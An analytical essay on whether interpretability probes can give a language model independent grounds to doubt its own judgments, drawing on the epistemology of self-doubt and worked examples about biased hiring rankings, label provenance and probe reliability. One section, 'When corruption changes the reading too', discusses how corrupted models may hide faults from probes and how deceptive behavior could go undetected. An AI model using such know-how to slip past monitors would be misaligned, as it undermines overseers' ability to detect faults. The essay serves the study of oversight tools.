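To treat someone as a thermometer is to use their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether people should treat themselves this way. Doing so seems to have an uncomfortable result, since a person couldn't reasonably trust her own convictions over someone else's unless she already had reason to think herself more reliable. White uses considerations about probability to suggest that this may not be as bad as it looks.

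Christensen puts Alicia in this position when he has her step back and consider herself as "a kind of measuring device". The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush turns the idea into an exact rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Let q be a claim, such as that Dana is the strongest candidate, and let P(q) = x mean that the agent has confidence x in q. The agent's reliability at that level of confidence is

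PR(q | P(q) = x) = y,

where PR is an objective probability. If the model is .9 confident that Dana is the strongest, and there is a 70% chance that such a claim is true when the model has that much confidence in it, then x is .9 and y is .7. Roush's rule is

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

So a model that learns this about itself should be .7 confident in Dana. Roush derives the rule by assuming that an agent's degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability and that her confidence in a claim should match what she takes its objective probability to be. The second assumption is a version of the Principal Principle.

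The rule uses the suspect process's own output. The process produced the figure of .9, and we need that figure to look up the right value of y, because reliability can vary with confidence. Psychologists find, for instance, that people tend to be overconfident when their confidence is high. If using a process's output were enough to disqualify a reason for doubt, nobody could learn from their own track record.

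An interpretability signal relies on activations, which come from the same process as the system's output, but it can still give a good reason to doubt that output. Similarly, a gap in a thermometer's mercury column is a good reason not to believe the temperature reading, even though you see both by looking at the same column.

Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, calculates what happens when an instrument turns out to be worthless. Suppose it reports either P or not-P and is right with probability r whichever of them is true. Someone who gave P a probability of p beforehand should, after a report of P, give it

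p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)].

If r is .5, the instrument is no better than a coin toss, and this expression equals p. A person who was .8 confident that a wall was red, saw it as red, and then learned that her color vision was no better than chance should go back to .8, dropping any confidence she gained from looking.

Schoenfield also argues that the comparison with instruments breaks down in some cases of self-doubt. In one example, a cargo pilot's gauge readings, E, strongly support either the claim that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles or the claim that she doesn't. She starts with .5 confidence that she has enough, reasons her way to high confidence, and then hears from ground control that she has hypoxia and that pilots with hypoxia do no better than chance at this reasoning. On the instrument view, she should return to .5. That requires her to return to .5 about whether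 E supports having enough fuel, and the formula takes her back there only if she started there. But if she started there, her confidence that she has enough fuel given E alone should also have been .5. E alone would then support neither claim, which contradicts the stipulation that it strongly supports one of them.

She could instead say that E supports the conclusion only in combination with her own judgment. Then she faces another problem, because her judgment was that E supports the conclusion, and she now thinks that E alone does not.

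This is a real difficulty for the instrument view, but it doesn't support the argument from shared activations, because it arises equally whether the pilot's warning comes from ground control, an altimeter or an instrument that reads her brain. It also doesn't affect the recruiter, who uses the model's ranking as a kind of testimony. Testimony is one of the cases where Schoenfield thinks the comparison with instruments works well.

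For the agent's own doubt, she sketches a repair that distinguishes a person's immediate answer from the one they would give after careful thought. When forming an immediate opinion, the pilot normally defers to her considered one, as she might to an expert's, but she stops deferring when she hears about the hypoxia. On this account, she is unsure about her own considered opinions rather than about what rationality requires. The repair might suit language models quite well, since an experimenter can ask a model for an immediate answer and then for another after long reasoning.

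### Whether an adverse reading undermines itself

A related objection is that an adverse reading from the probe is worthless whether it is right or wrong. If the probe is right to flag the ranking, the process is corrupt, so the probe worked on corrupt material and nobody should trust its result. If the probe is wrong, nobody should trust its result either.

Calling a suspect system's activations "corrupt material" is misleading, because they can be evidence of the fault. A police officer who suspects a driver of being drunk may ask him to walk along a painted line. If he staggers, that counts as evidence because the stagger comes from the impaired system. The officer assumes that drink affects how people walk, not that this driver can still walk well. If she asked him whether he was drunk, she would depend on his judgment, which may also be impaired. Running a probe is more like watching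 him walk, whereas asking the model whether gender swayed its ranking is like asking him whether he is drunk.

An adverse reading is evidence of bias only if biased and unbiased rankings leave different traces in the activations and this probe can detect the difference. Either condition can fail. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, use the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up won't reveal which one is magnetized, but a magnet will. A network's activations may similarly contain a difference that shows up only with the right tool. Still, neither condition requires the model to have reasoned well about Dana.

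Another version of the charge is about a model that accepts the reading. If the model knows that it is confident in its ranking, it seems unable to coherently believe that its confidence is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof. Suppose the model is more than .99 confident that Dana is the strongest candidate, and knows that it is. Suppose it also gives a probability of more than .05 to being confidently wrong about this, which means being very confident of the claim when it is false or very doubtful of it when it is true. Since the model knows that it is very confident, it can be confidently wrong only if Dana isn't the strongest. So it must give that a probability of more than .05, which leaves less than .95 for Dana, contradicting the .99.

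Andy Egan and Adam Elga accept the result. They think evidence of unreliability should lead the agent to change her belief, and that she can then say she was unreliable before. The encyclopedia entry objects that if she only ever admits to a past fault, it is hard to see what reason she has to change her present belief.

Roush's approach seems better here. The model can be .99 confident in Dana, be almost sure that it has this confidence, and think it more likely than not that the objective probability is only .7 when it is this confident. This is consistent with the laws of probability, which don't by themselves require confidence to match objective probability. The Principal Principle does require a match, so the model shouldn't stay in this state. But it can be in this state long enough to have a reason to lower its confidence, and a probe reading can supply that reason if rankings with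 such a reading have often been wrong.

### When corruption changes the reading too

So far, drinking has always affected the driver's walk. If a drink ruined people's judgment but left them steady on their feet, the officer's test would miss the drivers she is looking for.

Something like this could happen to a probe, because training can change what a probe reads from a model. Barez and colleagues warn that deceptive behavior may go undetected if models gain capabilities faster than researchers come to understand them. In its most serious form, which doesn't depend on an ambiguous word, the objection is that the tool and the process may go wrong in the same cases, so their errors aren't independent. The question is how much evidence is lost when that happens.

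Whether reading the suspect system's own activations defeats independence depends on what the probe reports. If the system may be hiding faults from the probe, a clean reading offers little reassurance, but a reading that shows a fault is still strong evidence. Steroid tests work the same way. Masking agents can hide steroids from a test but don't put steroids into an athlete's urine, so a positive result is damning even in a sport where masking agents are common.

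An invented example puts numbers on this. A company has 10,000 rankings, and 10% of them are corrupted, meaning that gender swayed them. The probe normally flags 80% of corrupted rankings and 5% of sound ones. But in a share d of the corrupted rankings, the corruption has also altered the activations so that they look like those of a sound ranking, and there the flag rate drops to 5%. The overall flag rate for corrupted rankings is therefore

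0.8 × (1 − d) + 0.05 × d = 0.8 − 0.75d.

If nothing is hidden, d is 0, and the probe flags 800 of the 1,000 corrupted rankings and 450 of the 9,000 sound ones. A flagged ranking therefore has a 64% probability of being corrupted (800/1,250), and an unflagged one has a probability of about 2% (200/8,750). As d rises, the counts for sound rankings stay the same and the other figures change as follows.

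| Hidden share (d) | Corrupted rankings with a flag | Probability of corruption after a flag | Corrupted rankings without a flag | Probability of corruption after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 64% | 200 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 425 | 49% | 575 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 125 | 22% | 875 | 9% |

The recruiter thought there was a 10% chance of corruption before she saw any reading. When nine tenths of the corruption is hidden, a flag still more than doubles that probability, to 22%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 9%, so she learns almost nothing from it. Hidden corruption therefore weakens the absence of a flag as evidence more than it weakens a flag, even though the probability after a flag changes more (from 64% to 22%) than the probability after no flag (from 2% to 9%).

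When d is 0, a flag is 16 times as probable for a corrupted ranking as for a sound one. This likelihood ratio falls to 8.5 when d is 0.5 and to 2.5 when d is 0.9. The absence of a flag is 4.75 times as probable for a sound ranking as for a corrupted one when d is 0, but only 1.65 times when d is 0.5 and 1.09 times when d is 0.9. So when half of the corruption is hidden, a flag is still strong evidence of corruption, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the ranking is sound.

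This is because hiding a corrupted ranking removes a true flag without adding a false one. The number of false flags stays at 450, so a flag is still evidence of corruption until very few true flags remain. Meanwhile, each hidden ranking adds to the corrupted rankings without flags, which originally numbered only 200.

Adverse readings can also become uninformative, however. If d is 1, the probe flags corrupted and sound rankings equally often, so a flag is no evidence either way. The example also assumes that the probe flags hidden cases as often as sound ones. If it never flagged hidden cases, a flag would raise the probability of corruption to only about 15% at d = 0.9. At d = 0.95, the probe would flag 4% of corrupted rankings and 5% of sound ones, so a flag would be very slight evidence that the ranking was sound.

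In practice nobody knows d, but for a single reading the recruiter can use the average of the values she thinks possible, as long as her uncertainty about d is independent of how common corruption is. The average is enough because the flag rate falls in a straight line as d rises. If she considers 0, 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely, she should expect 450 true flags alongside the 450 false ones. A flag then makes corruption 50% likely, and no flag leaves it at about 6%.

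The probe's false flag rate is also easier to estimate than the rate at which corruption is hidden. Engineers can estimate the false flag rate by running the probe on rankings they have good reason to think are sound. A few hidden cases of corruption in that sample would have little effect on the estimate, since the probe flags them at about the same rate as sound rankings. To estimate d, the engineers need rankings they know are corrupted, usually because they planted the bias themselves or caught it in some other way. That sample won't include kinds of corruption that nobody has planted or caught.

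A model's activations can be grounds for suspicion and can hardly ever clear it, but a reading that fails to clear a model isn't itself a reason to suspect it. At d = 0.9, a model with no flag has about as much reason for self-doubt as it had before anyone ran the probe. Christensen similarly argues that if Alicia learns she has taken a drug that affects only .01% of the people who take it, she should carry on much as if she hadn't been told. A model that had relied on clean readings, however, should become less confident that it is uncorrupted. If it had put the chance of corruption at 2% because the probe found nothing, and then learned that d was more like 0.9, it should raise its estimate back to 9%.

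### False flags

The comparison with doping holds only if nothing but steroids produces a positive test. If a laboratory's dirty glassware produces positive results for clean athletes, a positive result is no longer strong evidence of doping.

A probe has the same weakness if something other than corruption triggers it. For example, gender may have mostly swayed the rankings of candidates who had taken long career breaks. A probe trained on those rankings might learn to respond to career breaks, and would then flag a sound ranking because one of the candidates had taken three years off. A feature that researchers have mislabeled can also cause false flags.

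Suppose that, for reasons like these, the probe flags 40% of sound rankings instead of 5%, and that no corruption is hidden. It still flags 800 corrupted rankings, but it also flags 3,600 sound ones, so a flag raises the probability of corruption only from 10% to 18%. The absence of a flag lowers it to about 4%. The absence of a flag is now stronger evidence than a flag, the reverse of the earlier result, because it is three times as probable for a sound ranking as for a corrupted one, while a flag is only twice as probable for a corrupted ranking as for a sound one.

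When both problems occur together, neither a flag nor its absence is much evidence. If half of the corruption is hidden, and the probe flags those cases 40% of the time, the same rate as for sound ones, the probability of corruption is 14% after a flag and 7% without one.

The recruiter can recover some of the lost evidence if she knows what causes the false flags. Suppose career breaks cause them, and no one on the list has had one. She then needs to know how often the probe flags sound rankings of candidates without career breaks. If that rate is still 5%, and the other numbers in the original example also hold for these candidates, a flag on this ranking means a 64% chance that gender swayed it.

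## Whether the designers' labels and assumptions defeat independence

A probe learns to respond to career breaks from training examples that somebody chose, and most interpretability signals depend on similar choices. An adverse reading may therefore reflect an opinion the designers already held rather than a fault in the suspect process.

### The choices behind one probe

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open language model, and had to make a decision at every stage.

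She studied partisanship, and the property she chose was the party of a text's author. Her labelled examples were 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress. She preferred tweets to voting records because votes don't show how partisans talk. Some of the tweets have no political content but are still labelled by their author's party, so Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus" message counts as Republican text.

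Tam then trained a probe at every layer and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one. The AUC was close to .5 (chance) in the earliest layer, passed .92 at layer 14, and reached about .945 in the deepest layers. She chose layer 18 because she also wanted to steer the model, and a change at the deepest layer would have left no later layers to respond to it. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), another search for political directions, favored middle layers because the ideological signal was strongest there. That choice is sensible, but a layer chosen for its high score will tend to do a little worse on new data.

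The engineer's choice of classifier also affects how strong the signal appears. At layer 18, Tam's trained probe had an AUC of .945, while a simpler method, using the direction between the two parties' average activations, had an AUC of .715.

Classifying a single text also requires a threshold. The two parties' average scores at layer 18 were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify about 17% of each party's tweets. Moving it half a standard deviation toward the Republican average would misclassify 7% of the Democratic tweets and 32% of the Republican ones. The network is the same in both cases, so the engineer's choice of threshold reflects only which errors she prefers.

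Finally, a person has to choose a name for the result. Tam describes hers as evidence of partisan bias in the model, but she admits that the direction is just whatever separates these tweets and may not match other notions of political leaning. An agent in doubt should pay close attention to the name, because "this answer is biased" is a reason for self-doubt, but "this answer resembles tweets by Republicans" may not be.

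### Names written by a language model

Tam's sparse autoencoders had 32,768 features each, far too many to name by hand. Researchers therefore often show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and ask it for a description. They score the description by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in new texts. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good score shows only that the description separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, not which concept the feature stands for.

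A good score doesn't even show that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as they did for trained networks.

The describing model may also share the faults of the model under study. Suppose a feature is active mainly on men's résumés, and the hiring model treats it as a sign of leadership. A describing model from the same family, trained on much the same text, might label the feature "leadership" for the same reason. The recruiter would see a harmless label in exactly the cases where the ranking goes wrong, so the description's errors would not be independent of the hiring model's.

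Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found something similar with a more ambitious technique, in which a describer model takes in another model's activations directly and answers questions about them. They taught a target model facts about invented people, shuffled so that a person's name no longer suggested attributes such as nationality. The describer's answers matched the stereotypes associated with the names better than they matched the facts the target had learned. In another test, the describer had learned facts about invented people that the target had not. When given the target's activations, one method reported those facts between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact, when a faithful describer should have scored zero.

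Using the same model in both roles doesn't solve this. When Llama 3.1 8B described its own activations, it answered 64% of questions about ordinary facts correctly using the better of two methods. It also answered 64% correctly when given only the input text.

A describer related to the model being studied has an advantage when it reads activations directly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes models' success at explaining their own activations to their architecture, since a model already computes in that numerical space and an outside model needs a translation. But a describer that works from example texts doesn't read activations, so engineers lose little by using an unrelated model. The two unrelated models may still have picked up the same stereotypes from similar training text.

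### Where labels come from

The safest labels record facts that people can check without the model, such as the party of a member of Congress or a bias that engineers planted themselves. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' predicted votes with verified votes in parliaments. Such labels are independent in origin, but the checkable fact may not be the one in question. For example, a voting record can show that a model sides with a particular party, but not that the party is wrong.

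Labels can also come from the model's own outputs. This is harmless if the question is about the outputs. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers label each prompt by whether the model refused it. The transcript is the best evidence of whether the model refused, so a probe trained on those labels can show that refusal is decodable at some layer.

Training a probe on a model's assessments of its own reasoning is a bad method. Suppose gender swayed 100 rankings, but the model's answers identify only 20 of them when it is asked. Labels based on those answers would mark the other 80 as sound, and a probe that learned the labels perfectly would miss all 80. Such a probe lacks both independence of origin and independence of errors.

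The third source is human judgement, which is a problem when the people judging are parties to the dispute. There is good evidence that politics affects labelling. According to *EVINCE* (2024), a 2016 study by Budak and colleagues found that Republican annotators often saw news about Republican scandals as negatively biased, while Democratic annotators saw it as neutral. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) cites work by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer in which coders were more likely to read a sentence as supporting immigration if they believed it came from a left-wing party. Using a language model instead may not help, since *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) argues that models also use party names as cues.

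Training can pass these differences on to models. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, researchers fine-tuned separate models on labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents. The models agreed with one another more than the human raters did, but they still differed along partisan lines.

Labellers with opposed politics sometimes agree, though. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reported on 180,126 ratings of 24 models by 10,007 Americans. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. A label that both sides accept is much better evidence than a label from one side. But people can agree that an answer leans one way without agreeing that it is mistaken, because an accurate answer can also favor one side.

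### A probe that repeats its labellers' opinion

Suppose a city asks a language model whether rent control has reduced the local supply of rental housing. The model concludes that it has, with 0.8 confidence. A campaign group disagrees and pays for a "political bias" probe. Its labellers read 2,000 answers about housing and mark each one as biased or neutral. They sincerely believe that no fair reading of the evidence supports the model's conclusion, so they mark every answer that reaches it as biased. The probe's classifications match the labellers' on 95% of new answers. When the engineers run it on the model's answer, it classifies the answer as biased.

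This reading adds almost nothing, because everyone already knew what the model had concluded and what the labellers thought of that conclusion. Among answers that reach that conclusion, the probe will flag about the same share whether the reasoning was careful or slanted. If it flags 97% either way, the likelihood ratio is 1.

The model should still treat the labellers' view that it is wrong about rent control as testimony, and weigh it by what they know and how good their record is. Suppose that people like them would reject the conclusion 90% of the time if it were false and 60% if it were true. Their disagreement then divides the model's odds of 4 to 1 by 1.5, so its confidence should fall from .8 to about .73. If the model also treated the reading as a second piece of evidence of the same strength, it would count one opinion twice and its confidence would fall to .64.

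The model can say all this without relying on the disputed reasoning, because the labellers would have marked the answers the same way even if rent control had no effect on housing.

Labellers rarely judge answers by their conclusions alone. They may also have marked answers that used loaded words or left out important studies, and the probe may have learned to detect those faults. Engineers can test this by collecting answers that all reach the disputed conclusion and asking a panel with mixed views which ones are slanted. If the probe flags 80% of the slanted answers and 40% of the fair ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2. The flag then adds a reason for doubt beyond the labellers' disagreement, even though a campaign group paid for the probe.

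Definitions can have a similar effect without any partisan intent. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), two annotators decided which political side a model takes when it agrees or disagrees with a statement. Their agreement was good (a kappa of about .77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study doesn't count a model as biased if it agrees with both a statement and a reworded version with the opposite political meaning. This definition can therefore clear a model that contradicts itself but count one as biased for consistently taking one side, however good its reasons are. This may be useful to measure, but finding that a model is "biased" in this sense gives it little evidence about whether it reasoned badly.

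### Whether the disputed point is among the assumptions

A defender of probes can reply that every instrument rests on assumptions. People who use a mercury thermometer assume that mercury expands evenly as it warms, but they can still use it to check whether a patient has a fever. On this view, a probe's assumptions defeat its independence only if they include the point in dispute.

One test is to suspend judgement on the disputed claim and see whether the labels are still justified. In the rent control case they aren't, because the labellers had no other reason for calling many of those answers biased. Tam's labels are justified whichever party is right about healthcare, and a label recording that a candidate is a woman is justified whether Dana or Martin is the better candidate.

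The reply gives the right answer in these cases, but it is harder to apply when the labels depend on the disputed point without anyone noticing. Suppose engineers label rankings by whether the model "gave too much weight to leadership". To do this, they need a view about how much weight leadership deserves, and that view may already imply that Martin should have come first. They would avoid the problem if they instead labelled rankings by whether the order changed when someone swapped the candidates' names.

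The reply also needs some limit on what counts as a dispute. If Martin could disqualify an unwelcome tool just by disputing one of its assumptions, no tool could be used against anyone. He should have to give a reason for doubting the assumption, just as merely telling someone she might be a brain in a vat gives her no new reason to worry.

An assumption can be false even if nobody disputes it. Biologists who believed in the mesosome weren't arguing about how to prepare their samples, even though the preparation created the structures they saw. A reading that passes the test doesn't beg the question, but it may still be poor evidence.

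People can only check assumptions they know about. In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu complain that interpretability researchers seldom state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal claim follows from the data. For probes combined with ablation (deleting part of the activations), these include that the concept sits in a small part of the network and that the ablation removes all of it.

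Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Five treated a measure of success, such as how much an ablation changed the output, as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required. In a further sample of 30 papers, coders found the same practice in 19 under a strict rule and 26 under a looser one.

The audit is weaker than it looks from its totals. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. The coders of the 30 papers worked from titles, abstracts and other publication details, which can't show whether a paper discusses its assumptions in the full text. They also agreed only modestly on what counted as disclosure (a kappa of .26). Still, an agent who gets a reading from a published method shouldn't take for granted that someone has listed the method's assumptions.

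### Findings that come from the analysis

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for their number.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A probe on such a network could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so its activations still differ between a review that contains "wonderful" and one that contains "dull". The probe learns which differences go with praise, and a careless researcher could mistake this for something the network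 has learned.

The obvious remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones. If researchers run the same analysis on B random networks, and k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the probability of so good a score by chance is estimated as

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under .05. The researchers used 100 random networks. For film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, easily beat guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, it could do so only at the middle layers. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack the information, because much of it is already available from the words themselves.

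A probe for a candidate's gender would probably do well even on a network with random weights, since first names are in the résumés. A probe for whether gender swayed a ranking might also do well on one, if career breaks are a good clue. That probe could still give the recruiter a reason for doubt by showing which sorts of résumé cause trouble. But this would be evidence about the résumés, and she could have got it without looking inside the model.

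*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways for such work to fail. Estimation error occurs when a result depends on the particular sample or on too many uncorrected tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly, as a linear probe might if the model represents a concept nonlinearly. In a mismatch between estimand and claim, researchers measure one quantity and draw a conclusion about another, as when they show that gender is decodable and conclude that the model uses it. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The paper presents non-identifiability as the deepest failure because collecting more of the same data won't fix it.

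It gives a small example, restated here with résumés. Suppose a network copies one fact, whether the candidate is a woman, into two places, A and B, and lowers the candidate's score if either A or B is set to "woman". An explanation that mentions only A predicts every score correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. The two are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them. But if researchers set A to "woman" on a man's résumé, his score drops, which the explanation that mentions only B can't account for. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation that mentions only A. Researchers know which experiment to run in a network this small, but they may not in a large one.

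### One behavior, thousands of analyses

In the August 2026 preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale measured how much an explanation depends on the analyst's settings. He studied circuit discovery, a method of searching for the internal connections responsible for a behavior. The model was GPT-2 small, released in 2019, and the behavior was completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

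Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the ablation method, and the metric for judging a circuit. He took every option from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could have defended any of them. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit large or good enough to support a claim under his rules. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the circuit was spread.

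Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Using the same metric throughout reduced this only to 59.4%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behavior is in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, was that it is in the late layers.

Discovered circuits were steadier than random ones of the same size, so they carry some information. Part of their disagreement comes from differences in size. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and asked only which layers were responsible, the disagreement fell, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about where in the model the behavior takes place.

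The figure of 73.2% doesn't apply to probes. Mahale tested one model on one task and hasn't yet reported a replication. Circuit discovery also leaves far more room for choice than training a probe, because it selects from 32,491 connections without being given the correct ones, while a probe is trained to match labels. With the labels, layer and settings fixed, an ordinary logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution. Tam found that probes trained on different subsets of her tweets pointed in nearly the same direction from layer 14 onward.

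That is reassuring about the sample of tweets, but Tam didn't vary the property or the source of the labels in that comparison, and her two ways of finding a direction gave very different results. Mahale's worry also applies more strongly to "The model stores gender at layer 18", which is a claim about location much like his, than to "Gender swayed this ranking". The second claim depends less on where the engineer looked, because probes at several layers might all support it.

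His method applies directly to probes. Suppose an engineer could justify using any of three layers, two classifiers, two sets of labels and four thresholds, which makes 48 combinations. She runs them all on the ranking of Dana and Martin. If 43 of them flag it, her choice of settings didn't create the finding. If only 20 do, a reported flag depends as much on her choice of settings as on the model. Even if all 48 flag it, the labels could still be wrong, because both sets could contain the same mistake.

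### What the controls restore

Comparing a trained network with random ones helps with independence of origin, because it shows whether the finding depends on what the model learned or would have come out of the analysis anyway. The comparison doesn't test the labels, though. In the rent control case, a probe could do better on the trained model than on any random network and still detect only the conclusion the labellers disliked.

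Engineers keep held-out labels back from training and use them for testing. If the same people wrote both the training labels and the held-out labels, a good score shows only that the probe has learned those people's judgements, as with the campaign group's 95%. Labels from another source are more useful. A planted bias, like the one engineers used to test Martin's probe, gives the test independence of origin and can also show whether the probe has independence of errors.

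Fixing the settings in advance guards against a different threat to independence of origin, an interested analyst who keeps trying settings until she gets the answer she wants. If each of 48 combinations had a 5% chance of flagging a sound ranking, and their errors were unrelated, the chance of at least one false flag would be 91%. Real combinations overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Mahale committed his plan publicly before the main run and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. This prevents an analyst from choosing settings after seeing the results, but it can't improve a bad choice made beforehand. The campaign group's labelling rule would be no better if the group had registered it a year in advance.

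None of these controls secures independence in Christensen's sense, because that depends on how the agent uses the reading.

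## Probe readings and the confidence a model already has

A probe with good labels and settings that the engineer fixed in advance can still give a model no reason to change its confidence. Suppose a model is 55% confident of an answer, and a probe flags the answer as probably wrong. If the probe flagged it only because the model's confidence was low, the 55% already reflects that doubt, and lowering it further would count the doubt twice.

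A probe adds information beyond the model's confidence if, among answers the model gives with the same confidence, it still separates the right ones from the wrong ones. Most of the evidence comes from factual questions because researchers can look up the answers, which they can't do for judgments such as which of two candidates is better.

### Holding confidence fixed

Let c be the model's confidence in an answer. The likelihood ratio of a flag at that level of confidence is

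LR(c) = P(flag | answer wrong, confidence c) / P(flag | answer right, confidence c).

After a flag, the odds that such an answer is wrong are the prior odds multiplied by LR(c). If LR(c) is 1, the flag should not change the odds, however well the probe performs across all the model's answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and is calibrated, so 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A probe flags 6 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. It therefore flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 6, so a flag raises the odds that an answer is wrong from 1:9 to 6:9. Of the 15 flagged answers, 9 (60%) are right, and of the 85 unflagged answers, 81 (about 95%) are right. The model should therefore lower its confidence from 90% to 60% if it learns that an answer was flagged, and can raise it to about 95% if it learns that the answer was not.

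A probe that only re-reads the model's confidence can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones among these 100. Any flags it gives are noise, so it flags right and wrong answers at the same rate. If that rate is 20%, it flags 2 wrong answers and 18 right ones, and a flagged answer is still 90% likely to be right.

The same useless probe can look impressive when engineers test it on answers of mixed confidence. Suppose the model also gives 100 answers with a calibrated 50% confidence, and the probe flags all of these and none of the others. It catches 50 of the 60 wrong answers and flags only 50 of the 140 right ones. Its AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones is about .74, well above chance. Yet at each level of confidence it flags either every answer or none, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

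Poor calibration can also make a probe look informative when it isn't. Suppose a model is right only 75% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Even random flags will seem to work, because flagged answers will be right 75% of the time instead of 90%. But unflagged answers will be right just as often, so the flag gives no additional reason for doubt. The model should lower its confidence to 75% in both cases because of its track record.

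The test needs many answers, since a good model makes few mistakes when it is confident. If the probe flags six of only ten wrong answers, that result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

The result also depends on which measure of confidence the engineer holds fixed. Two such measures are output probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, and verbal confidence, which is the figure it gives when asked how sure it is. A probe that only recovers output probability doesn't help an engineer who already has that number, but it could still help a recruiter who has seen only the model's stated confidence of 90%.

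### Reading errors from the words of an answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested how well probes detect a model's mistakes. They used ten datasets and two versions each of two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models gave free-form answers, which the researchers compared with the known correct ones. They then trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether an answer was right.

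Earlier researchers usually took the activations from the end of the prompt or the end of the response. Orgad and colleagues took them from the words that make the response right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. This improved the probes a good deal.

They compared the probes with methods based on output probability and with the model's self-assessment, which is the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The table gives the AUC of the probe and of the best version of each other method reported in their main comparison. WinoBias consists of sentences in which an occupational stereotype can lead a reader to link a pronoun to the wrong person.

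| Model and dataset | Probe | Output probability | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | .85 | .75 | .74 |
| Mistral, WinoBias | .92 | .59 | .45 |
| Mistral, Math | .92 | .71 | .60 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | .83 | .79 | .73 |
| Llama, WinoBias | .93 | .61 | .63 |
| Llama, Math | .95 | .89 | .62 |

Agolli cites the first row, .85 against .74, as evidence that a model can contain information about its errors that its self-assessment misses. The probe also scores higher than output probability, .85 against .75, which is a harder test. A probe that only reproduced a measure of confidence couldn't score higher than that measure, as long as the model's more confident answers are more often right. So, sampling error aside, the gap means that the probe picks up something that output probability leaves out.

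A better measure of the model's confidence might capture some of what the probe detects. On the Mistral trivia questions, averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in the response gave an AUC of .60. Taking the lowest probability among the answer tokens raised it to .75 without a probe. Orgad and colleagues say they didn't compare every existing method, and a measure based on how often the model repeats its answer might close more of the gap with the probe.

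The WinoBias rows look the most relevant to hiring, and they show the largest gaps. But a probe could do well there by recognizing sentences that go against a stereotype, if those are the ones the model tends to misread. The probe scored .82 for Mistral at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, so much of what the probe detects must come from the question. A flag is therefore better evidence that the model often fails on similar sentences than of how it handled this particular one.

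But question difficulty can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues had Mistral answer each question 30 times, then used the probe to select the answer most likely to be right. Since all 30 answers were to the same question, its difficulty couldn't help distinguish the good answers from the bad ones. The selected answers were more accurate than the model's ordinary answers, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of trivia question. The gains were largest where the model showed no preference for the right answer across its attempts.

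Probes had more trouble with mistakes that a model makes consistently. Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by the pattern of a model's answers over repeated attempts and trained probes to recognize each pattern. Across the four models, the AUC was between .84 and .90 for questions that drew many different answers, but between .59 and .67 for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. If repetition is a sign of confidence, probes are weakest on confident errors, where they would be most useful.

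### Moving a probe to new questions

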